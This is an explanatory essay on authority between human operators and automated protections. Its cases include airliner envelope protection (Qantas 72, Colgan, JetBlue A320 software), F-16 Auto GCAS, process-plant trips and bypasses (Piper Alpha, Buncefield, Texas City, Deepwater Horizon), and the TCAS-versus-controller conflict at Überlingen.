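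Boeing's design philosophy makes the pilot the final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. Supporters often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around 5g, twice what an A320 would allow, and landed the badly bent aircraft. But a hard bank limit might have prevented the roll, if the controls were powerful enough to counter the uneven thrust.

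Hard limits can't give an aircraft speed or height. In June 1988 an Air France A320 flew low and slowly past an air show at Habsheim, France, with its engines idling. The captain added power too late, and the aircraft sank into trees, killing three of the 136 people on board. The limits kept the aircraft from stalling, but it had too little energy left to climb.

According to Airbus (2023), the protections remain after any single system failure, but some or all can be lost after several. The aircraft then switches to "alternate law", in which the pilot can stall it, as the crew of Air France 447 did in 2009. Whether the pilot or the protections prevail on an Airbus therefore depends on the flight control mode.

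### Gottröra

Automation can also prevail because the pilots don't know it is there. On 27 December 1991, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81 of the Scandinavian airline SAS took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged both engines, which were mounted at the tail. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it kept breaking down.

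Reducing power can stop a surge, and the captain eased back the right throttle. But a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration advanced the throttles again, putting more strain on the damaged engines. The manufacturer had designed it for a different emergency, an engine failure while climbing at reduced power to limit noise. Nobody at SAS knew its aircraft had this function. Both engines failed less than 80 seconds after take-off. The crew glided to a field near the village of Gottröra, where the aircraft broke into three pieces, and all 129 people on board survived.

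Swedish investigators mainly blamed SAS's procedures for failing to make sure the ice was gone. They listed the thrust function and the pilots' lack of training in engine surges as contributing causes. The pilots could have overridden the thrust function by disconnecting the autothrottle, but this was of little use because nobody had told them the function existed.

### Qantas 72

The Qantas crew knew about the aircraft's protections but could not stop one that was acting on false data. On 7 October 2008, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings, or spikes. Two minutes later, the nose dropped sharply.

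The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains the flaw in how the flight control computers handled angle-of-attack data. The computers compared values from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers returned to live data, they could treat it as real. The high angle-of-attack protection and a related function then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

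The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft dropped again, more gently. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

After the second drop, the computers switched to alternate law, which removed the protections. The crew noticed that the aircraft no longer trimmed itself and concluded that it was in direct law, an even more basic mode. The ATSB found that they were wrong, though they landed safely.

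A soft limit, which pilots can override, would probably have prevented few of the injuries on Qantas 72, because the first jolt threw people to the ceiling before any pilot could have corrected it. The accident therefore does not prove that pilots should always be able to overpower the computers. The better remedy was to stop the computers from acting on the data spikes, and Airbus redesigned the software to do that. The flaw had affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

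An override would have mattered more on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the matching pair and rejected the one correct sensor, and the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew levelled off by holding the stick back, but had to keep holding it until they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft in alternate law. So Airbus pilots can remove a hard limit only by disabling equipment that supplies its data, and they have to know which equipment to disable. European regulators soon told A320-family crews how to do this.

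### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising on autopilot in smooth air from Cancun to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigators. The upset probably happened as control passed between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the airline traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it.

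Four weeks later, Airbus warned operators that the computer's newest software, L104, was vulnerable to solar flares. Regulators ordered airlines to replace it before the next flight, in most cases by reloading the previous version. The order covered some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). About 1,000 of these aircraft needed different hardware. Many airlines finished the software change overnight.

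The L104 software was meant to make hard limits available more often. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), it added a nose-up limit in alternate law and kept the protections working after the loss of both flight augmentation computers, which help steady the aircraft. The second change addressed a danger known from December 2014, when an AirAsia A320 lost both computers while its crew were trying to reset them in flight. The aircraft went into alternate law, climbed steeply and stalled, killing all 162 people on board.

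Investigators have not established that a protection function caused the JetBlue upset. A misfiring nose-up limit could in principle push the nose down, but no official finding suggests that this happened. The US investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Premium research interface* (2025), an independent archive, lists only a concern about the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, still listed a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. It kept the ban on software version L104 but permits other approved versions.

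The solar explanation is also uncertain. Radiation levels that day were unremarkable, according to Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*, which excerpts BBC and Space.com reports. A stray particle could still be responsible, because one can flip a bit in a computer's memory without a solar storm. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software safety engineer, suspects that such flips are quite common at cruising altitude and that most designs tolerate them. Daniels guesses that L104 added functions that the other computers did not cross-check.

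EASA's worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to overload the structure. The load-factor limit is meant to prevent such overloads, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the computer that moves the elevator. Soft limits don't remove this risk, because a 777 pilot's commands also pass through computers in normal operation.

### Crashes that protection would probably have prevented

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the captain pulled it back when he should have pushed it forward. The aircraft also had a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to lower the nose, but a pilot could overpower it. It activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

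The stick pusher correctly pushed the control column forward, but it was a soft limit, and the pilot overrode it. A hard angle-of-attack limit would probably have saved the aircraft, since the sensors and controls were working and the aircraft still had enough height to recover.

A bank limit would probably have saved Kenya Airways Flight 507, a Boeing 737-800 without fly-by-wire controls. The aircraft took off from Douala, Cameroon, on a dark night in May 2007. The captain called for the autopilot, but nobody confirmed that it was on, and it wasn't. The aircraft rolled slowly to the right, and no one corrected it. When a warning sounded at about 35° of bank, the captain's confused inputs made the bank worse, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 114 people on board. An A320 in normal law holds its bank angle when the pilot lets go of the stick, so the slow roll would probably not have developed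 in one.

In January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The captain held the stick fully back in the last moments, and the NTSB found that the aircraft's protections let him do this without risk of a stall. They also reduced his final nose-up command, so the aircraft may have hit the water slightly harder than necessary.

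### A recovery the pilot can refuse

The US Air Force chose a different arrangement for its F-16 fighters. High g forces can make a pilot pass out, and a busy or disoriented pilot may not notice the ground approaching. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares a fighter jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. It waits because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The requirements Air Combat Command describes include activating only when a collision would otherwise occur.

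An F-16 pilot can refuse the recovery by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot doesn't press it, so the recovery goes ahead. Pressing a separate switch is also more likely to be deliberate than overpowering a stick pusher. The Colgan captain's mistake and his override were the same movement, a pull on the column, so a panicking pilot could override the protection without deciding to.

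Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the total may now be higher. These saves are unusually strong evidence because a diving jet with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But the totals don't show how often the system intervened needlessly. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes is an estimate of its potential.

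Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026 after the pilot reported a mission computer fault, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The jet did not have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), one former F-16 pilot said that earlier installation might have prevented several of Taiwan's crashes. Another warned that the system could not have worked in this crash if the mission computer had failed, because it relies on that computer's data. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

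Airliners could adopt the separate switch but not the whole arrangement, because a 5g pull would injure unbelted passengers and exceed the load an airliner is designed to take.

### What accident rates can settle

Airbus reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight are 89% rarer in the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. This is good evidence that the newer aircraft are safer. It does not show that hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the protected aircraft. It also does not separate the effect of protection from that of other improvements between generations, such as better displays, warnings and training.

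Comparing Airbus with Boeing directly is no better. Boeing's most common airliner, the 737, isn't fly-by-wire, so its record reflects an older kind of control system. Its MAX version also had MCAS, software that moved the tail without a command from the pilots. The 777 and 787 mostly fly long routes, with few take-offs and landings per hour flown, while the A320 makes many short trips. Analysts would also have to decide how to count a crash like AirAsia's, in which the aircraft had hard limits but they were no longer active when it stalled.

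Even a fair comparison would include too few accidents to be reliable, and the less safe design could easily have the better record. Suppose hard limits halved the risk, from two fatal loss-of-control accidents per 50 million flights to one, and a fleet of each design made 25 million flights. The soft-limit fleet would average one accident but have a 37% chance of none. The hard-limit fleet would average half an accident but have a 39% chance of at least one.

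The individual cases are more informative, though they don't consistently favour either design. Hard limits do best when the sensors are right and the pilot is confused, as at Buffalo. The ability to override them helps most when the sensors are wrong and the pilot has time to work that out, as on the Lufthansa flight. Nobody has published how often each situation arises. Airlines already record routine flights, and they could use those recordings to count every time a protection activated and whether the pilot or the sensors were right. That count would be a much better basis for choosing between the two designs than the number of crashes.

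## Alarms, bypasses and the right to shut down: process plants, 1988 to today

Unlike an airliner in flight, a refinery or an oil platform can usually stop when something goes wrong. In principle, whoever first sees danger could shut it down, but a shutdown costs money, restarting is dangerous, and the oil may be coming from another site whose staff work for a different company. In five major accidents between 1988 and 2010, people or equipment that could have stopped the process did so too late or not at all.

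### The layers of a process plant

The first layer of protection is the control system, which keeps levels, temperatures and pressures in their normal range. If one of them drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator, who should correct it. If the operator doesn't, a trip stops the flow or shuts down the unit. Relief valves and firefighting equipment come after that.

Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying the failure rates. If operators fail to deal with an alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100, both should fail one time in 1,000. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If the alarm and the trip share a gauge, a stuck gauge disables both, so an independent trip has its own sensor and logic, and preferably its own valve.

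People can undo this arrangement by bypassing a trip, usually for maintenance, testing or start-up, or by keeping a plant running when they should stop it. Operators, managers and head office may disagree about whether to shut down, and no device resolves that disagreement in the way a nuclear priority module selects which command reaches a pump.

### Piper Alpha: stopping someone else's oil

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. At about 21:45 on 6 July 1988, one of its two pumps for condensate, a liquid separated from the gas, stopped and would not restart. The night shift turned to the other pump. They knew it was out of service for maintenance, but they also knew that the work had not begun.

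They did not know that another team, working under a separate permit, had removed the pump's relief valve and put a metal cover over the opening. *Piper Alpha*, by the chemical engineers Macleod and Richardson, explains that the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade and not by location, so a search there might not have revealed the valve permit. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the cover probably leaked about 30 kilograms of condensate, which exploded at about 22:00. Most of the physical evidence was at the bottom of the sea, so the inquiry had to rely heavily on survivors' accounts.

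The explosion broke an oil pipe and started a large fire. Pumps should have started automatically to spray the platform with seawater, but the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers, whom the pumps could drag towards the intakes. The crew on Piper Alpha did this whenever divers were in the water, which was most of the time, while other platforms did it only when divers were working close to an intake. An earlier audit had recommended changing the practice. Smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them.

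It is uncertain how much the pumps would have helped. The explosion may have damaged the water pipes, and Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that scale had blocked many of the spray heads. Macleod and Richardson think water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay their failure, though it would not have put out the oil fire.

Piper Alpha was also connected to other platforms. Its oil flowed to a terminal at Flotta, in Orkney, through a pipeline that held about 70,000 tonnes (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*). Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, pumped oil into the same line. The emergency valve at Piper Alpha's end apparently did not close tightly, so their oil could flow backwards into the fire. The oil burned in a pool beneath the pipes that carried gas to and from other platforms. The gas pipe from Tartan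 burst at about 22:20, and two more burst at 22:50 and 23:20. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* attributes the delay to crews who did not feel they had the authority to stop without instructions from shore. The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that Claymore's manager had no permission from the company's control centre to stop, that Tartan's manager was following a superior's direction, and that production continued because of the cost of a shutdown.

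By law, each platform already had someone in charge. Britain had required a registered manager on every offshore installation since 1971, after an inquiry into another rig's collapse called for an "unquestioned authority" on board. But a manager who waits for head office to approve a shutdown has that authority only in name, and the production schedule takes priority.

Even with clearer authority to shut down, the two managers might have acted too late. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind accidents, cites Cullen's view that stopping the oil before 22:20 would probably have delayed the first gas pipe's failure. He was less sure that stopping it later would have helped, because gas from Tartan was by then feeding the fire. But the managers seem to have learned of the explosion only shortly before 22:20, since it had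 cut off Piper Alpha's communications, so even a manager sure of his authority would have had only a few minutes to act. A standing rule to stop pumping whenever contact with Piper Alpha was lost could have worked faster, but it would have caused some unnecessary shutdowns.

Macleod and Richardson judge, however, that the neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the gas pipelines fast enough to make any real difference.

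The British government accepted all of Cullen's recommendations. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that each operator would have to present a "safety case" showing how it identified and controlled its major hazards (Hansard, 1991). The regulator would examine the case and audit the results, but would not write detailed rules for every situation. Wakeham's reason was that safety objectives offshore often conflict. They did with the fire pumps, where the crew had reduced an obvious danger to a few divers by accepting a remote one to 226 people.

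### Milford Haven: when to give up

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several units. For about five hours, operators kept running or tried to restart one of them, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the unit's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, and the excess went into the flare system, whose pipes were meant to carry gas. At 13:23 a corroded pipe in that system broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

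In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two and a half seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate, so operators silence them to stop the noise. Most of the alarms also had a high priority, which made the priorities nearly useless.

The valve display misled the operators much as the valve light had at Three Mile Island, but they could have found the fault by comparing how much liquid was entering each vessel with how much was leaving. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the screens lacked an overview of the process, which would have made this comparison easier. It also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

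No one disputed the operators' right to shut down, but they had no defined limit at which they had to. Each new problem seemed fixable, and fixing it distracted them from deciding whether to continue. With a limit set beforehand, such as stopping if a vessel keeps filling for a certain time without explanation, they would not have had to make that decision during a flood of alarms.

### Texas City: a start-up without a supervisor

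Eleven years later, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separated components of petrol. On 23 March 2005 they pumped liquid into it for about three hours while the outlet was closed. The procedure called for a level of about 6.5 feet, but according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated, the liquid reached about 158 feet.

The level gauge could measure only the bottom few feet of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that range, the display showed a level that was below ten feet and slowly falling. One high-level alarm had sounded early in the filling, but a second, separate one failed. No trip stopped the flow when the liquid level was high. The tower overflowed through its relief system into a drum, and liquid shot out of the drum's open stack. The explosion injured about 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near temporary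 offices that BP had put close to the unit.

Start-ups are among the most dangerous times in a plant, because conditions change quickly and operators do much of the work by hand. BP's own rules called for experienced supervision. The supervisor who knew the unit left in the morning for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over, so one control-room operator had to run three units. The day shift had also received conflicting instructions about where to send the liquid, which helps explain why the outlet stayed closed.

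Operators on this unit routinely filled the tower higher than the procedure allowed. SINTEF explains that they did this to keep the tower from running dry and damaging equipment. It draws on a distinction between taking a risk, which means choosing a dangerous option after weighing it, and running a risk, which means acting without seeing the consequences. The Texas City operators ran a risk, because they did not know that the tower was overfull or that overfilling it could cause a disaster.

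A right to stop the job would have done little for people in that position, but a trip on a separate high-level sensor would have helped much more because it would have acted whatever the operators believed. SINTEF also found that the refinery's managers had made safety depend more on the operators by saving money on technical safeguards, while also cutting the operators' training and supervision.

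### Buncefield: a trip that nobody knew was off

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had a trip meant to stop the flow at a high level, which the Texas City tower lacked. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into one of the depot's tanks through a pipeline. At about 03:00 the tank's gauge stuck, as it had done 14 times in the previous few months. The high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound.

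An independent switch at the top of the tank should then have sounded an alarm and shut off the flow. A padlock was meant to hold the switch's test lever in its working position. British investigators found that the people who installed and ran the switch had not understood what the padlock was for. They had left it off, so the switch did not work. The tank began to overflow at about 05:35. About 25 minutes later the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday.

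In effect, somebody had bypassed the trip without knowing it. No one had authorised the bypass, no display showed it, and no one was watching the tank more closely to compensate. The fire pumps on Piper Alpha were off because of a decision that people at least knew about and could have reversed.

The depot's supervisors also controlled the flow in only one of the three pipelines that supplied the site. Staff elsewhere, who could not see the tank, set the flow in the other two, including the one that was filling it. The supervisors had little information about those two lines and could not easily change the flow in them. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the overflowing tank rose by more than half. A working switch would have made this division of control much less dangerous.

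### Deepwater Horizon: two people in command

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP hired to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. A pipe connected the rig to the well, and a stack of valves on the seabed, called the blowout preventer, could seal the well in an emergency. An emergency disconnect was supposed to close the well and release the rig so that it could move away.

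Transocean's installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the captain commanded it while it was travelling between wells and in an emergency. The US Coast Guard traced this arrangement to a clerical error in the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. The error had put the rig in a class that allowed split command.

On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, and eleven people died. Command should have passed to the captain once the explosion happened, but the arrangement did not say who would declare the emergency or how the others would know. The Coast Guard found that authority did not pass immediately and that the captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect. A crew member pressed the disconnect button several minutes after the explosions, but the rig stayed attached, probably because the explosions had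 already cut the cables or hydraulic lines to the seabed.

Of the five accidents, this one had the clearest confusion about who was in command, but it probably made little difference. The disconnect had most likely stopped working by the time the captain asked for permission. A faster decision would have helped only before the first explosion, when gas alarms were already sounding on the bridge. The bridge crew had no clear instructions on when to use the emergency shutdown, which could have stopped the engines that may have ignited the gas.

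The crew and BP's representatives had an even earlier chance that evening, when they tested whether the well was sealed. They convinced themselves that it was, despite pressure readings that showed otherwise. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they had the authority to act but misread the evidence.

The crew had also turned off part of the alarm system. A technician testified that the general alarm was set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Somebody on the bridge had to sound it by hand.

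### What a bypass costs

Plants need bypasses because technicians have to test trips, and because some trips would prevent start-up, for example by stopping a pump that has no flow yet. The risks of bypassing a trip are easy to underestimate.

Suppose a trip fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. It then reduces the risk 100-fold. If operators bypass it 5% of the time, it works as designed for the other 95% and never works during the bypass. The chance that it fails when needed is

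0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

or about six times in 100. The risk reduction drops from 100-fold to about 17-fold. The table compares this with some variations.

| Situation | Failures per 100 demands | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Never bypassed | 1 | 100-fold |
| Bypassed for 5% of demands | 6 | 17-fold |
| The same, with a trip ten times as reliable | 5 | 20-fold |
| Bypassed for 20% of demands | 21 | 5-fold |
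| Bypassed for 5% of demands, with an operator standing in who fails one time in ten | 1.5 | 69-fold |

Buying a better trip barely helps, because almost all of the remaining failures happen while the trip is bypassed. Even a perfect trip would reduce the risk only 20-fold.

The risk from bypassing a trip depends on the share of dangerous moments that fall within the bypass, which may be larger than the share of time the trip is off. Operators often bypass trips during start-ups, when things are most likely to go wrong. A trip that is off for 5% of the year could easily miss 20% of the occasions when the plant needs it.

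In the last row, one person has the sole job of watching the level and stopping the flow, which restores much of the protection. That person needs a working gauge other than the one under repair, a clear limit, and permission to stop the flow without asking anyone. The calculation assumes that this person is at least as reliable as a typical operator responding to an alarm, which seems reasonable for an hour but less so for a month.

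### Rules for trips, alarms and stopping work

Under the international standard IEC 61511, first published in 2003 with a second edition in 2016, companies decide how much risk reduction each trip must provide, then design, test and maintain the trip to achieve it. A trip in the standard's lowest class reduces risk by more than 10-fold and up to 100-fold, and one in the next class by more than 100-fold and up to 1,000-fold. The trip in the table starts at the top of the lowest class. With no change to the equipment, bypassing the trip for 5% of demands takes it close to the bottom of that class, and bypassing it for 20% takes it below the class.

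The standard also calls for companies to control bypasses. In a typical permit system, someone other than the requester approves each bypass. The permit states the reason, the substitute protection and when the bypass ends, and the control room displays it until then. Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers ask how many overrides are in place today and why. Permits can show this for requested bypasses, but only regular testing would have found the one at Buncefield. After that accident, British regulators called for automatic overfill protection, separate from the ordinary gauge, on large petrol tanks like those at Buncefield.

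The main American standard for alarms is ISA-18.2, published in 2009 and revised in 2016. It treats a signal as an alarm only if it requires a timely response from an operator. Companies are supposed to review every alarm, record how the operator should respond, and remove those that require no action. A common definition of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. At Milford Haven, two operators together received alarms at about 25 times that rate.

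Cutting alarms also raises a question of authority, because someone decides which alarms the operator will not hear. Software can suppress alarms that predictably follow a shutdown, which helps if the designers predicted correctly. Silencing the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon also began as a remedy for too many alarms.

The right to stop work became law for American offshore operations in 2013. Any worker may stop a job that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Each facility must also identify one person with "ultimate work authority", and everybody on board must always know who that is, even when it changes. This requirement comes very close to the engineers' general lesson, and it directly addresses the split command on the Deepwater Horizon.

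A written right to stop work can still be hard to use. In the 1991 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers who asked questions about safety feared getting "not required back" on their files. Wakeham answered that anyone with evidence of victimisation should send it in. A worker who stops a job faces the personal consequences at once, while nobody can prove that continuing would have caused an accident. Companies can reduce those consequences by making some stops compulsory, so that the worker is following a rule rather than challenging a manager.

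### Have the failures continued?

Recent CSB investigations have found similar problems. In September 2022, liquid overfilled a tower at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, and flowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Two workers drained it onto the ground, where the vapour ignited and killed them both. In its 2024 report, the CSB counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, about five a minute, and criticised the refinery for relying on people to prevent an overflow that automatic protection could have stopped. BP, which was running the Toledo refinery at the time, had also owned the Texas City refinery when it exploded in 2005.

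In 2025 the CSB reported on a fire at Marathon's renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California. A heater tube had overheated and burst during a start-up in November 2023, and a nearby employee suffered severe burns.

These cases cannot show whether alarm floods and dangerous start-ups have become rarer, but published standards have not eliminated them. IEC 61511 and ISA-18.2 were well established by 2022, but many plants are older than the standards, and adding an independent trip to an old unit costs money and usually requires a shutdown.

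## Control changing hands, 2002 to 2017: Überlingen, Air France 447, Asiana 214 and the John S. McCain

On the Deepwater Horizon, command was supposed to pass from one person to another in an emergency, but the arrangement left it unclear when. Four accidents between 2002 and 2017 involved similar confusion about control. Over southern Germany, an air traffic controller and the aircraft's collision-avoidance system gave one crew opposite instructions. Over the Atlantic, two pilots moved separate sticks at the same time. At San Francisco, an airliner slowed down because its crew thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Near Singapore, a US destroyer turned into a tanker's path after its steering had moved to the next console without anyone realising. In all four, the equipment that determined whose command took effect worked as designed.

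### Überlingen: climb or descend

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), a last defence that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders on nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and calculates how soon each aircraft could come dangerously close. At cruising height, it announces "traffic, traffic" when another aircraft is about 50 seconds away. If the danger remains about 15 seconds later, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend.

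The two aircraft's TCAS units exchange radio messages so that one selects up and the other down. If both select the same direction at the same instant, the unit with the higher identification number switches. TCAS calculates its advisories on the assumption that pilots will respond within about five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If each aircraft moves away from the other at that rate for half a minute, they gain 1,500 feet of vertical separation, but if one crew goes the wrong way, they may gain none.

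On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, under the same Zurich controller. He was working alone because his employer had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light. He noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, describes the last 50 seconds before the collision.

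| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew begin to descend |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
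| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction at once. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls pulled back, but a second later the controller repeated his order to descend, and two seconds after that the pilot pushed forward again. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. The Boeing's crew did not tell him about theirs until 23 seconds after receiving it, when he was busy with another aircraft. Both aircraft descended more than 1,000 feet, almost in step, and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

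### Which order came first

The Tupolev crew had some grounds for obeying the controller. Their airline's manual described keeping a lookout and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS also called it a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their best judgement in a conflict. But it told controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, which implied that TCAS came first.

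BFU counted the crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the collision, along with the controller's late instruction. It listed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules among the deeper causes. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had drawn different procedures from ICAO's ambiguous text. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot's website Code7700, notes that American pilots already followed TCAS over the controller. Two crews in the same airspace could therefore be following opposite rules, and neither would find out until a controller and TCAS disagreed.

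A controller's instruction had conflicted with TCAS in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS then told the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, so both aircraft went down until he saw the DC-10 and dived beneath it. The dive injured about 100 people. The two aircraft carried 677 people and missed each other by little more than 100 metres. Japan asked ICAO to give TCAS priority over controllers' instructions, but its investigators did not complete their report until July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen.

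ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

The opposite rule, that crews should follow the controller over TCAS, would disable TCAS whenever a controller made a mistake, which is when crews need it. The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he had spoken only to the Tupolev, so the Boeing's crew would have had to ignore their own advisory and remain at their assigned height. TCAS can also coordinate both aircraft within a second or so, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time and works from a radar picture that is several seconds old.

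The rule has not eliminated the problem. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. At the time of the Überlingen collision, TCAS could reverse its advisories in some conflicts, but the conditions for a reversal were not met. A later version of the software is better at detecting when one crew is going the wrong way, and it then reverses the other crew's advisory.

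### Washington: no advisory to follow

Giving TCAS priority over air traffic controllers helps only when TCAS issues an advisory. Designers made it withhold resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet because an instruction to descend near the ground could cause a crash, and the many aircraft close to an airport would set off needless alerts.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS had announced traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. According to AVweb's report on the NTSB's final report of February 2026, the system worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because the jet was too low. The helicopter had no integrated system for traffic alerts. Investigators thought newer systems, ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters, could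 have greatly reduced the risk.

Here authority had moved in the other direction, from the controller to a crew. Under a practice called visual separation, pilots who report seeing another aircraft become responsible for avoiding it. The helicopter's crew accepted that responsibility believing they had the jet in sight, but they couldn't carry it out if they were looking at the wrong aircraft. They were wearing night vision goggles and flying above the maximum height for their route, and a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

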